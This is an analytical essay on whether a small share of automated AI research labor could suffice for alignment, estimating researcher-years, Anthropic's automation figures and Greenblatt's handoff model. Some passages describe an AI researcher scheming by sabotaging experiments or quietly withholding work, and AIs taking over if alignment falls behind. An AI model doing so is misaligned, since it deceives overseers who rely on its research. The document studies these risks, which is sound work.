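# Whether a small share of automated research labor would suffice for alignment

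## The claim and the three things it can mean

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check them. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Alignment has always been the much smaller field. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, and about six times as many by 2025. Even these counts may include people who work on dangers other than misaligned AI.

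OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that their most advanced models already help to develop the next ones. If AI systems end up doing most AI research, they could do far more of it than any human workforce could. A small alignment share, meaning the fraction of a developer's research labor that goes to alignment, would then be large in absolute terms. This is the basis for the claim that one or a few percent of automated research labor might be enough for alignment. The claim is appealing because developers would have to give up so little. A company could keep some 97 percent of its AI labor on capabilities and still, perhaps, do more alignment research in a year than the whole field has done so far.

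### What alignment researchers do

Much of the work consists of experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, describe a typical one. The researcher picks a failure, such as deception, that has a public benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule). She measures how often the model deceives, proposes a training method that should make it more honest, trains the model and measures again. She also checks that the improvement holds on tests that were not used to develop the method, because a model can learn to pass one test without becoming more honest. Finally, she checks that the model is still about as good at ordinary tasks, because a model can avoid lying by refusing every question. Chen and colleagues had AI agents run this loop instead of people, partly because benchmark scores can show whether the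 fix worked without relying on anyone's opinion.

Other alignment problems have no such score. Suppose a model has worked out that a long piece of software contains a flaw that no human reviewer can find. A developer who wants the model to report what it has concluded can't just reward the answers that reviewers accept, because that teaches the model to satisfy reviewers. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, and Chen and colleagues list it among the tasks that are hard to supervise. So far, progress on it has had to come largely from argument. One researcher proposes a training scheme, another thinks of a case in which a dishonest model would pass, and the first revises or abandons the proposal.

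Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calls this second sort of work conceptual and defines it as theoretical or judgment-driven work on what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. He includes benchmark design, although the people who run the experiments often do it. The deception experiment therefore depends on a conceptual decision about what counts as deceiving. He also distinguishes direct alignment work, which is more engineering than science, such as auditing a particular system's training data or monitoring that system while it trains.

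Alignment research differs from capabilities research much more in its aim than in its method. Experiments in both can use the same code, chips and skills. Cotton-Barratt expects AI systems that can automate capabilities research to be able to run alignment experiments too, so he sees little need to speed up the automation of those experiments. He thinks conceptual work is harder to automate because it gives no verifiable signal of progress. If he is right, a headline figure for automated alignment labor could for some time consist almost entirely of experiments.

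### Why developers expect to give the work to AI

The main reason to automate alignment research is speed. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up capabilities research, which yields more capable systems. In the other, safe access to capable systems improves people's ability to handle the next ones safely. Takeoff is the period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise much faster than before. Carlsmith argues that if the capabilities loop runs on AI labor during takeoff while alignment research still depends on scarce, slow human labor, the humans will not have enough time unless the problem needs very little work or someone holds capabilities back.

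Some people close to the technology think this period is near. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193* reports that by early November 2026 Anthropic had told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

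In 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that humans might never solve the whole alignment problem themselves but could aim for an AI system just capable enough and just aligned enough to speed up alignment research. That research would then help to align more capable successors. He called such a system a minimal viable product for alignment, borrowing a term from start-ups. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since machines work faster and can try many ideas at once. It would not have to be perfectly aligned either. Leike's confidence rested largely on the view, which he also gave on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one for many tasks, including alignment research. He acknowledged the serious drawback that a system that can speed up alignment research is probably very close in design to one that speeds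 up capabilities research more.

Carlsmith sets the bar higher, using the term for AI labor that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues for aiming there first. Building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so if humans can build the superintelligence unaided, they can build the automated researcher too. But humans might be able to build only the automated researcher unaided, in which case building it first is the only way to reach an aligned superintelligence.

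OpenAI turned the idea into a program in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to pursue the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its training. OpenAI did not expect this method to carry over to superintelligence, because people cannot reliably judge systems much smarter than they are. The team would instead build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute (the computing power of specialized chips) to multiply its work. To align that first researcher, the team planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behavior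 and its traces inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether the team's methods would catch them.

OpenAI pledged this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team never received it, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25. OpenAI says it folded these researchers into its broader research arm, according to Holmes in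 *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more exact figure in The New Yorker in 2026, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at between one and two percent of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. The figure is not directly comparable to OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent, which was a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The later figure seems to refer to the company's total compute, which may have grown since then, and it leaves out alignment work by OpenAI's other teams. Still, every account puts the team far below 20 percent, and an alignment share of one or two percent seems a less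 pessimistic assumption given that a leading developer reportedly gave about that much compute to its flagship alignment team.

The idea survived the end of the team, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, is critical of using AI agents for a growing fraction of alignment research but calls it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. Such a plan may eventually reach handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems run alignment research without checking each step. Carlsmith uses the word only for a more extreme condition, in which humans no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good, and he points out that automation does not require going that far. People could read the work as it appears and step in only where they find a problem.

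Whether that is safe depends heavily on scheming, which means an AI covertly and strategically pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. A scheming AI researcher could sabotage its experiments or hold back good work it was able to do. If it held back work, the developer would see a large amount of labor going in and never learn what was missing.

### Exceeding the past, keeping pace, and making superintelligence safe

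"A small share would be enough" can mean three things, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

The claim can mean that a small share of automated research labor would exceed all the alignment work humans have done so far. Whether that is true depends on how many researcher-years of work AI systems supply. A researcher-year is the work one competent human researcher does in a year, and converting AI labor into this unit requires assumptions.

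The claim can mean that the same small share would let alignment keep pace with accelerating capabilities, so that the methods for making a new system safe exist by the time the system does. Whether this is true depends on how much new alignment work each advance in capabilities creates and how soon the next advance comes, and hardly at all on the size of past effort.

The claim can also be about the outcome, meaning that the work would make superintelligence safe. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem includes giving evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. By that standard, a superintelligence that happened to be safe would not count as a solution if nobody could know it was safe.

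The claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose humans have so far put 5,000 researcher-years into alignment, and AI systems at one developer then do a million researcher-years of research in a single year. The developer gives 1 percent of that to alignment, which is 10,000 researcher-years, or twice all the previous work. The other 990,000 go into capabilities and produce five new generations of models within the year. Each generation differs enough from the last to need 4,000 researcher-years of new alignment work before anyone can rely on it, so the five need 20,000 in total. By the end of the year, the fifth generation is already running, but the alignment work has covered only two and a half generations. Alignment has fallen behind, and if the fifth generation is superintelligent, nobody has made it safe.

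Doubling the share to 2 percent would close the gap in this example, but alignment could still fail. Suppose the methods that worked on the first four generations all relied on people noticing bad answers, and people cannot judge the fifth generation's answers. When the developer tried to align the fifth generation, it would have more than enough labor but no method to apply.

Rocketry offers a real example of this. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* roughly estimates the work that led to the Moon landings. The early pioneers put in some 250 to 350 person-years between 1903 and 1945. The German V-2 program took 3,000 to 5,250, about ten times as much or more, in under a decade. In 1945 that program dwarfed all earlier work on rockets, but it was less than 0.2% of the total up to the end of the Apollo program, which was about 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years. An effort can therefore be many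 times larger than everything before it and still be a tiny share of the work a problem requires. Nobody knows whether alignment is a problem of that size, and the comparison is not evidence that it is.

The outcome could also be good with hardly any further work, if the problem turns out to be easy. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control. It also reports that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no more progress on alignment. Christiano, by contrast, says that none of the proposed fixes for models that cheat and lie can yet be relied on. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent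 if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Leike, an optimist, conceded in January 2026 that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman. These researchers disagree widely about how hard the problem is, and counting researcher-years will not resolve that disagreement.

Carlsmith describes two ways alignment could still fail after a developer has built a good automated alignment researcher. The problem might be one that no amount of research at the level of top human experts would solve. Or some amount would solve it, but the developer does too little for lack of time, compute, staff or attention. Giving alignment a larger share of automated research labor helps only in the second case. In the first, Carlsmith thinks the remaining options are to not build superintelligence or to find a way to enhance human researchers.

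Whether alignment keeps pace depends on how fast capabilities advance as well as on alignment's share of the labor. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and pass each threshold only after showing that enough safeguards are in place. If companies obeyed such a rule, alignment would keep pace by definition, because they would delay capabilities until it caught up, and a small share would mean a longer delay instead of a larger risk. The proposal is still some way from such a rule because, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies follow the rules, or what would happen to a company that broke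 them.

Without a rule of that kind, the claim depends on how effectively a large amount of AI labor produces alignment progress, and skeptics have proposed four limits on that. These limits don't affect the comparison with history, which covers only the amount of labor put in.

- **Serial time:** some steps in research must follow one another, and extra workers cannot shorten them.
- **Compute:** experiments need chips as well as researchers, and the supply of chips does not grow just because the number of AI researchers does.
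- **Checking:** someone has to tell sound alignment research from research that only looks sound, and on some questions even experts may be unable to.
- **Human judgment:** as long as people choose the problems and decide which results to trust, their attention stays scarce however much AI labor there is.

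## How much research labor a small share would supply

To tell whether a small share of AI labor would exceed all past alignment work, we need an estimate of each. Past work is easier to estimate, because the field is small enough to count its researchers. The amount of AI labor depends on how many copies of a system a developer can run and how much research each copy does, and estimates of the second are mostly guesswork.

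### The human work so far

Transformer's figures, about 100 full-time researchers in 2018 and six times as many by 2025, can be used to roughly estimate the field's total labor from 2018 through 2025. If the field grew at a steady rate, about 29 percent a year, the total is some 2,300 researcher-years. If it added the same number of people every year, the total is 2,800. A round figure of 2,500 lies between the two.

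A more detailed count from 2025 agrees with the later of Transformer's figures. It lists 67 active technical AI safety organizations with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. About 500 more people work on AI policy, governance and advocacy, and the figure of 2,500 excludes them. The compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an intuitive guess at each organization's staffing.

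Such a count can be too high or too low. Technical AI safety includes research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), which many people would not call alignment. The compiler also counted each organization's present staff for every year since its founding, which inflates the early years. But the 2025 edition gave higher numbers for past years than the 2022 edition did. One reader took this as a sign that each edition misses people already working in the field, and suggested that the true figure for 2025 might be 50 to 100 percent higher.

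Work done before 2018 and during 2026 adds perhaps 1,000 researcher-years. The total could therefore be 2,000 or 7,000, but it is very unlikely to be 50,000. The calculations below use 2,500, with 10,000 as a deliberately high alternative.

### The break-even share

The share of AI labor that would just match this past work is:

**break-even share = past human work ÷ (AI labor per year × years available)**

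Assume that past work totals 2,500 researcher-years and that one year is available. A 1 percent share of AI labor would then match the past work if AI systems supply 250,000 researcher-years of labor a year. With a 5 percent share, they would have to supply only 50,000. If they supply less than 2,500 a year, even all their labor would not match the past work.

If takeoff leaves six months instead of a year, the break-even share doubles, just as it would if the amount of AI labor were halved. The formula holds AI labor constant, but that labor would probably grow quickly during takeoff, in which case alignment would break even sooner.

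### From chips to researchers

A 2023 calculation shows how to convert computing power into a number of researchers. In its scenario, a developer trains a model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023, then runs copies of the model on the same chips.

Language models produce text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The developer's chips could perform about 10²¹ operations a second at full capacity, and about half that in practice. The model would have about 11 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and would need roughly two operations per parameter to produce a token. Dividing the practical rate by the operations per token gives about 23 million tokens a second, rounded to 20 million.

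To convert tokens into research labor, the calculation assumes that 100 tokens achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's work, and that the AI can split those tokens into ten parallel streams of ten. Each stream runs at 50 tokens a second, so one AI researcher with ten streams produces 500 tokens a second and does five seconds of human work every second. Twenty million tokens a second is enough for 40,000 such researchers.

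These AI researchers also work around the clock, while a person works about eight hours a day. That gives another factor of three, so each AI researcher does 15 months of human work in a calendar month. Together, the 40,000 do 600,000 researcher-years of work a year.

The published version gave 15,000 researchers, each doing 15 months of work a month. This seems to be a mistake, because it divides a total that leaves out the gain from working around the clock (230,000 seconds of human work per second) by a speed that includes it (15). Treating the two consistently gives 46,000 researchers from the unrounded 23 million tokens, or 40,000 from the rounded figure. With 40,000 researchers, the yearly labor rises from 225,000 researcher-years to 600,000.

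In the original scenario, the developer stops advancing capabilities and puts all of this labor into alignment. Giving alignment only a small share is a much harder test, but the total supply is large enough to meet it. One percent of 600,000 researcher-years per year is 6,000, which would match the 2,500 researcher-years of past work in five months, or in 13 months using the uncorrected figure.

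The same calculation also covers a larger model, trained with 1,000 times as much compute over four months instead of twelve. A developer with enough chips to train it could run about 100 times as many copies, or 4 million AI researchers on the corrected figures. One percent of their labor would exceed the human total in a day and a half.

### Three million labor-years a year

A 2025 estimate starts at the point of handoff rather than with chips. It assumes AI systems that outperform top human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy, and that try hard to do the right thing even on hard-to-check, open-ended work. It puts their labor at about 3 million years per year, with very wide error bars and each copy running at effectively 50 times human speed. It also assumes that the developer gives 20 percent of its resources to alignment.

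The 3 million must already include the copies' speed, because the published results follow only if it does. Dividing 3 million by the speed multiplier of 50 gives 60,000 copies working at any time, and 20 percent of them is 12,000. In two calendar months, each does 100 months of work, or a little over eight years. The estimate gives this as about 8 years of work from 10,000 people. Over six months, the same group would do 25 years of work.

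With a share of 1 percent, 600 copies would work on alignment, about as many as the people in technical AI safety in 2025, and each copy would work 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would supply 30,000 researcher-years a year, or 2,500 a month, so they would match the whole human effort from 2018 to 2025 in one month. With a share of 5 percent, 3,000 copies would match it in six days.

| | 2023 calculation as published | 2023 calculation corrected | 2025 estimate |
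|---|---|---|---|
| AI labor per year, in researcher-years | 225,000 | 600,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Time for a 1% share to match 2,500 researcher-years | 13 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| Time for a 5% share to match 2,500 researcher-years | under 3 months | 1 month | 6 days |
| Time for a 1% share to match 10,000 researcher-years | 4.4 years | 20 months | 4 months |

The 2025 estimate holds the AI systems' ability fixed, although the developer is spending the other 80 percent of its resources on improving them. Its author expected the systems to become as productive as the original versions would be if they ran five times faster. At that point a 1 percent share would supply 12,500 researcher-years a month, more than even the high figure for past human work.

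The size of the human total therefore matters little. Raising it from 2,500 to 10,000 increases the time from one month to four, and the uncertainty about how much an AI system contributes is much larger than fourfold.

### What counts as a researcher-year of AI labor

The 2023 calculation depends most on its assumption that 100 tokens equal one second of research, a number its author admitted to more or less making up. At that rate, a researcher-year takes about a billion tokens, counting eight hours of work every day of the year. A person speaking at a normal pace produces three or four tokens a second, so the assumed rate is about 30 times as fast as a researcher could talk. It's hard to tell whether that is generous, because a good idea that can be written down in a few hundred tokens may take millions of tokens of failed attempts to find.

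The results scale directly with this guess. If an AI system needs 1,000 tokens to replace a second of research, the corrected calculation gives 60,000 researcher-years a year, and a 1 percent share takes over four years to match the human total. If 10 tokens are enough, the same share takes about two weeks. Nobody has measured the rate for alignment research as a whole, and there may not be a single rate.

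One reason is that AI systems have a different mix of strengths from people. A system may write code in minutes that would take a researcher a week, yet be unable to tell which of two experiments is worth running. An average over these tasks is a poor measure of how much research gets done, because a project needs all of them. The 2023 calculation's author thought a better model might be one in which AI systems automate tasks one at a time, and each task becomes easy to do in any quantity once they can do it.

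The arithmetic is very different under that model. Suppose an alignment project takes a person 100 hours, with 80 spent writing code and running experiments and 20 spent choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI systems take over the 80 hours without needing any of the person's time, the person can finish five projects in the time one used to take. Adding more agents does not raise this number, because each project still takes 20 hours of the person's time. A field of 600 people would therefore do the equivalent of 3,000 researcher-years of work a year, whether alignment gets 1 percent of a developer's AI labor or 50 percent.

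Even so, the field would match its past 2,500 researcher-years in ten months. If AI systems could do only half of each project, output would double to 1,200 researcher-years a year, and matching the past would take just over two years. So automation can let the field match its past output quickly even when AI systems cannot do the whole job. But in this model the speed depends on how many kinds of task AI can do, and raising the alignment share beyond a low minimum has no effect.

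The quality of the work matters as well. The human total combines the work of beginners and leaders in the field, while the 2025 estimate counts years of work at the level of top human experts. A headcount would understate the contribution of such systems if they existed, but it may overstate that of the systems running in 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes an internal Anthropic survey of 18 researchers, only one of whom thought the company's model Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist outright.

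Finally, a year of AI labor counts as a researcher-year only if the system is really trying. The 2025 estimate assumed this, and a critic objected that an argument about solving alignment should not assume AI systems that are already aligned. The estimate's author agreed that such systems might never exist and put the chance of scheming by default at this level of capability at around 40 percent. Copies of one model are likely to share its goals, so a developer would probably get either nearly all of the expected research or very little that it could trust. Subtracting 40 percent from the labor would therefore misrepresent the risk.

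### How much AI labor there is now

Developers do not report their AI labor in researcher-years. The closest figures are in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, which covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) its Claude models perform, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

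The first of these measurements is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

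The 26 percent is the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads, not the share of research labor it supplies. At AL3, Claude does a great deal of the work on tasks it does not lead, and at AL4 people still supervise. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

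A deeper problem with any measure of this type is that having AI systems changes what work a company does, as a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out. When code takes little effort to produce, engineers ask for tools and tests they would never have written themselves. AI then accounts for a larger fraction of the work, but some of that work was worth little, so the company may not have gained the equivalent of as many researchers as that fraction implies.

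Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each did as much per hour as a human researcher, the agents would supply 90,000 researcher-years of labor a year, because they work around the clock. A 1 percent share would then take almost three years to match the human total. But many of these agents are doing engineering, such as writing code and setting up infrastructure, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats as separate from research. An hour spent fixing a failed test does not count as an hour of research, on alignment or anything else.

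Another approach is to estimate how much the company's research has sped up and infer how much labor would explain the speedup. Staff surveys are an unreliable way to measure that speedup. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

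METR later got much closer access. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though with significant uncertainty. It was told that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working autonomously.

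Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said of the speedup that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

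Even if we knew exactly how much research had sped up, we would still be unsure how much labor that took. Research also needs chips, so doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling the labor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and reads a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight times. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. If that gain was fourfold, as the post's title supposes, researchers would need to be about 40 times as productive, which the post considers far too high.

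An example with an invented headcount shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI has doubled its pace of progress. AI is adding the equivalent of 4,000 researcher-years a year if that took a fivefold increase in the researchers' working speed, and 39,000 if it took a fortyfold increase. One percent of that added labor would take about 60 years to match past human alignment work in the first case and more than six years in the second. Both estimates are rough, partly because one faster researcher is worth more than several slow ones when steps have to be done in order. But they suggest that one percent of a leading developer's AI labor in 2026 would fall well short of matching past human alignment work within a year, and that the claim depends on AI labor that does not exist yet.

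Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research might be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. He used only a few months of data, from an index with all the weaknesses above. If the projection is right, the number of copies a developer can run would matter much more than it does now, and the two larger calculations would become better guides.

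### How much of it goes to safety

Anthropic's figures also separate safety from other work, though they do so by compute, not labor. In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, safety received about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI R&D, and about 12 percent of the compute used for the part of that R&D that AI systems drove. A likely reason for the difference is that large training runs, which mostly serve capabilities, use a lot of compute but little agent labor.

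Both figures are higher than the one or a few percent in the claim, but they cover more than alignment. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation as examples of what Anthropic counts as safety. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is valuable, but it doesn't make the model pursue what its users intend, so the alignment share could be well below 12 percent. But Anthropic calls its estimates conservative, and Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without using as much computing power as training a frontier model.

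If Anthropic divided its 30,000 agents the way it divides its compute, about 3,600 would work on safety. If each did as much in a year as one human researcher, they would match the past human total in a little over eight months; at a tenth of that rate, they would need about seven years. Anthropic has not published anything that would settle which estimate is closer.

One week at one company is also weak evidence of a trend. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing work, classify it as capabilities or not, and disclose the totals. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, but the same records could show how much compute is left for other research. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points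 of a company's compute, the error could be larger than the entire alignment share.

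## Exceeding past effort versus keeping pace with capabilities

Matching the 2,500 researcher-years that humans have put into alignment would be reassuring if that were a large part of the work required. It could be, if alignment involves a fixed amount of work. Researchers might eventually find a method that keeps working as AI systems become more capable, so that they would only have to reapply it to align each new system. Suppose humans have done a tenth of the research needed to find that method. AI systems would have to supply the other 22,500 researcher-years. The 2025 estimate is 3 million years of work per year, and 1 percent of that labor would be enough to finish the research in nine months.

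But each advance in capabilities may need new alignment research. People might align one generation of models by grading their answers, the next by having AI systems help with the grading, and a later one by methods nobody has thought of yet. In that case, there is no fixed total to compare past work with, and whether the labor suffices depends on how much alignment research each advance requires and how much labor is available before it arrives.

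A final method would give alignment an advantage over capabilities research, which looks more like an endless series of better algorithms. AI researchers would have to find the alignment method only once, before systems became too dangerous to work with. Without such a method, a small share of research labor would have to keep being enough as capabilities advanced.

Some plans for handoff don't require a final method. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference", a condition in which the AI systems that humans defer to are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Each generation still needs new alignment work, which the previous generation does. Wisdom and competence also have to improve, probably by more than they would if developers only advanced capabilities. The plan therefore depends on each generation finishing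 its work in time.

### The condition for keeping pace

Call an advance from one level of capability to a higher one a capability step. Alignment keeps pace if, for every step:

**alignment share × research labor available during the step ≥ alignment labor the step requires**

The hypothetical developer from earlier had 200,000 researcher-years of AI labor for each generation of models. One percent of that was 2,000 researcher-years, half of what each generation needed.

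Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally makes it easier for alignment work to exceed past effort but doesn't help it keep pace with capabilities. Suppose the AI researchers become ten times as fast at both. The 1 percent share rises to 100,000 researcher-years a year, which is 20 times all the past alignment work in that example, up from twice. But the developer now produces 50 generations a year instead of five. Each generation still comes with 200,000 researcher-years of labor, 2,000 of them for alignment, so alignment falls behind exactly as before.

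The reason is that capabilities research itself determines how long a step lasts. If all the labor that does not go to alignment goes to capabilities, the step ends when that labor has done the capabilities work the step requires. The condition then becomes:

**alignment share ÷ capabilities share ≥ alignment labor required ÷ capabilities labor required**

With a 1 percent share of the labor, alignment keeps pace only if making the new system safe takes at most 1/99 (about 1 percent) as much labor as creating it. A 5 percent share raises that limit to a little over 5 percent. If the two jobs take equal labor, alignment needs half of the total.

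The number of AI researchers and their speed drop out of the comparison, leaving only the relative returns to labor in alignment and capabilities research. People who agree about the quantity of AI labor can therefore still disagree about whether a small share would suffice.

The speedups from AI cancel out only if AI helps both fields equally. If it makes capabilities research ten times as fast and alignment research five times as fast, half as much alignment work gets done during each step in capabilities as before. Alignment work per step also falls if some of it has to wait for people, who do not speed up. More chips can also shorten each step by advancing capabilities without extra research labor. But if a shortage of compute holds back capabilities research more than alignment research, steps last longer and a small share of research labor gets more alignment work done in each one.

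The steps may also differ in difficulty. Work on one generation may carry over to the next, so alignment research could get ahead during easy steps and use that lead on a hard one. Falling behind for a while could also be tolerable if the systems were too weak to do serious harm. The requirement to keep pace is strictest when a system that is not yet aligned could take control.

### A 5 percent share before handoff

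In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also made the estimate of 3 million years of labor, tried to quantify this race. He was discussing Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), which defends the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's claim is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Greenblatt asked whether the claim would still apply after a million AIs somewhat smarter than humans had each spent 100 years on alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that nobody was likely to get that much work out of AI systems without a pause or a substantial slowdown.

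Greenblatt disagreed, but said the question made him notice he had never properly analyzed whether a small, constant share could keep up. He then imagined a company that always spends 5 percent of its resources on reducing the risk of an AI takeover and never slows down for long. The 5 percent excludes safety work the company would do for commercial reasons. For example, if models cheat in training and become less useful as a result, fixing the problem comes out of the capabilities budget.

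His model has two stages, divided at the point where AI systems become capable enough to take over all safety work. He thinks this takes more ability than automating AI research, but perhaps less than beating top human experts at everything. Replying to Rogero's *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb* (2025), he explained that the AI systems must reliably pursue the intended aims when people defer to them on safety research, including on open-ended work that is hard to check. They also must not turn against people once they understand their own motives better, but they do not need perfect human values.

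For the stage before handoff, he supposed that such systems arrive in late 2030, that AI becomes a superhuman coder a year earlier, and that a year before that it makes AI research labor three times as productive. Safety research then runs at its ordinary pace for three years, at an average of 2.5 times that pace for the fourth year, and at four times for the fifth, which adds up to 9.5 years of research in five calendar years. AI labor helps at this stage, but far less than the estimates in millions of researcher-years suggest, because the systems that could supply that much labor do not exist until the stage ends.

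Greenblatt put the default chance that the handoff systems are scheming at 40 percent. He thought a well-spent 5 percent would reduce it to about 15 percent, while the spending he expected from AI companies would reduce it to about 25 percent. Even systems that are not scheming might lack the judgment or commitment for handoff. He put the chance of failure for that reason at 20 percent if the company spent its safety budget well and 60 percent if it spent it as he expected. He estimated the overall chance of catastrophe at this stage to be about 25 percent with ideal spending and about 70 percent with the spending he expected.

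The 70 percent follows from his other numbers, since a 75 percent chance of avoiding scheming times a 40 percent chance of avoiding the other failures is a 30 percent chance of success. The same calculation for ideal spending gives a 32 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 25, unless the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. He later added that 60 percent was too pessimistic, and he thought the real situation was more hopeful than the model because developers might slow down or pursue plans that don't involve handoff.

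The alignment share is 5 percent in both cases, so the whole difference between 25 and 70 percent comes from how the company uses it. The 60 percent partly reflected the possibility that a safety team would not seriously work toward handoff. If Greenblatt is roughly right, a company could gain more by redirecting its existing safety work than by increasing it.

### A 5 percent share after handoff

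The second stage starts with aligned AI systems that have taken over safety work, while the company uses the other 95 percent of its resources to advance capabilities. Greenblatt guessed that alignment would succeed if more than 100,000 of these systems, working in parallel, could each do 20 years of work before capabilities advanced by three standard deviations. He presumably meant standard deviations of ability among human experts, which measure how widely the experts are spread around their average. Three would then be a very large gap, since on a bell curve about one person in 740 is that far above the average. He assumed that 20 years would be enough to find a method that keeps working for more capable systems, and that otherwise the AIs would take over.

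This totals 2 million researcher-years, or 800 times all the alignment work humans have done so far. A small share of automated research labor could therefore exceed all past effort and still fall far short of Greenblatt's best guess at what safety requires.

He assumed that the systems work at 40 times human speed and that 5 percent of the company's AI labor is more than 100,000 systems. At that speed, they would do 20 years of work in half a year. He thought there was about a 65 percent chance that capabilities would advance by three standard deviations within half a year, so at this point the model looks bad for alignment.

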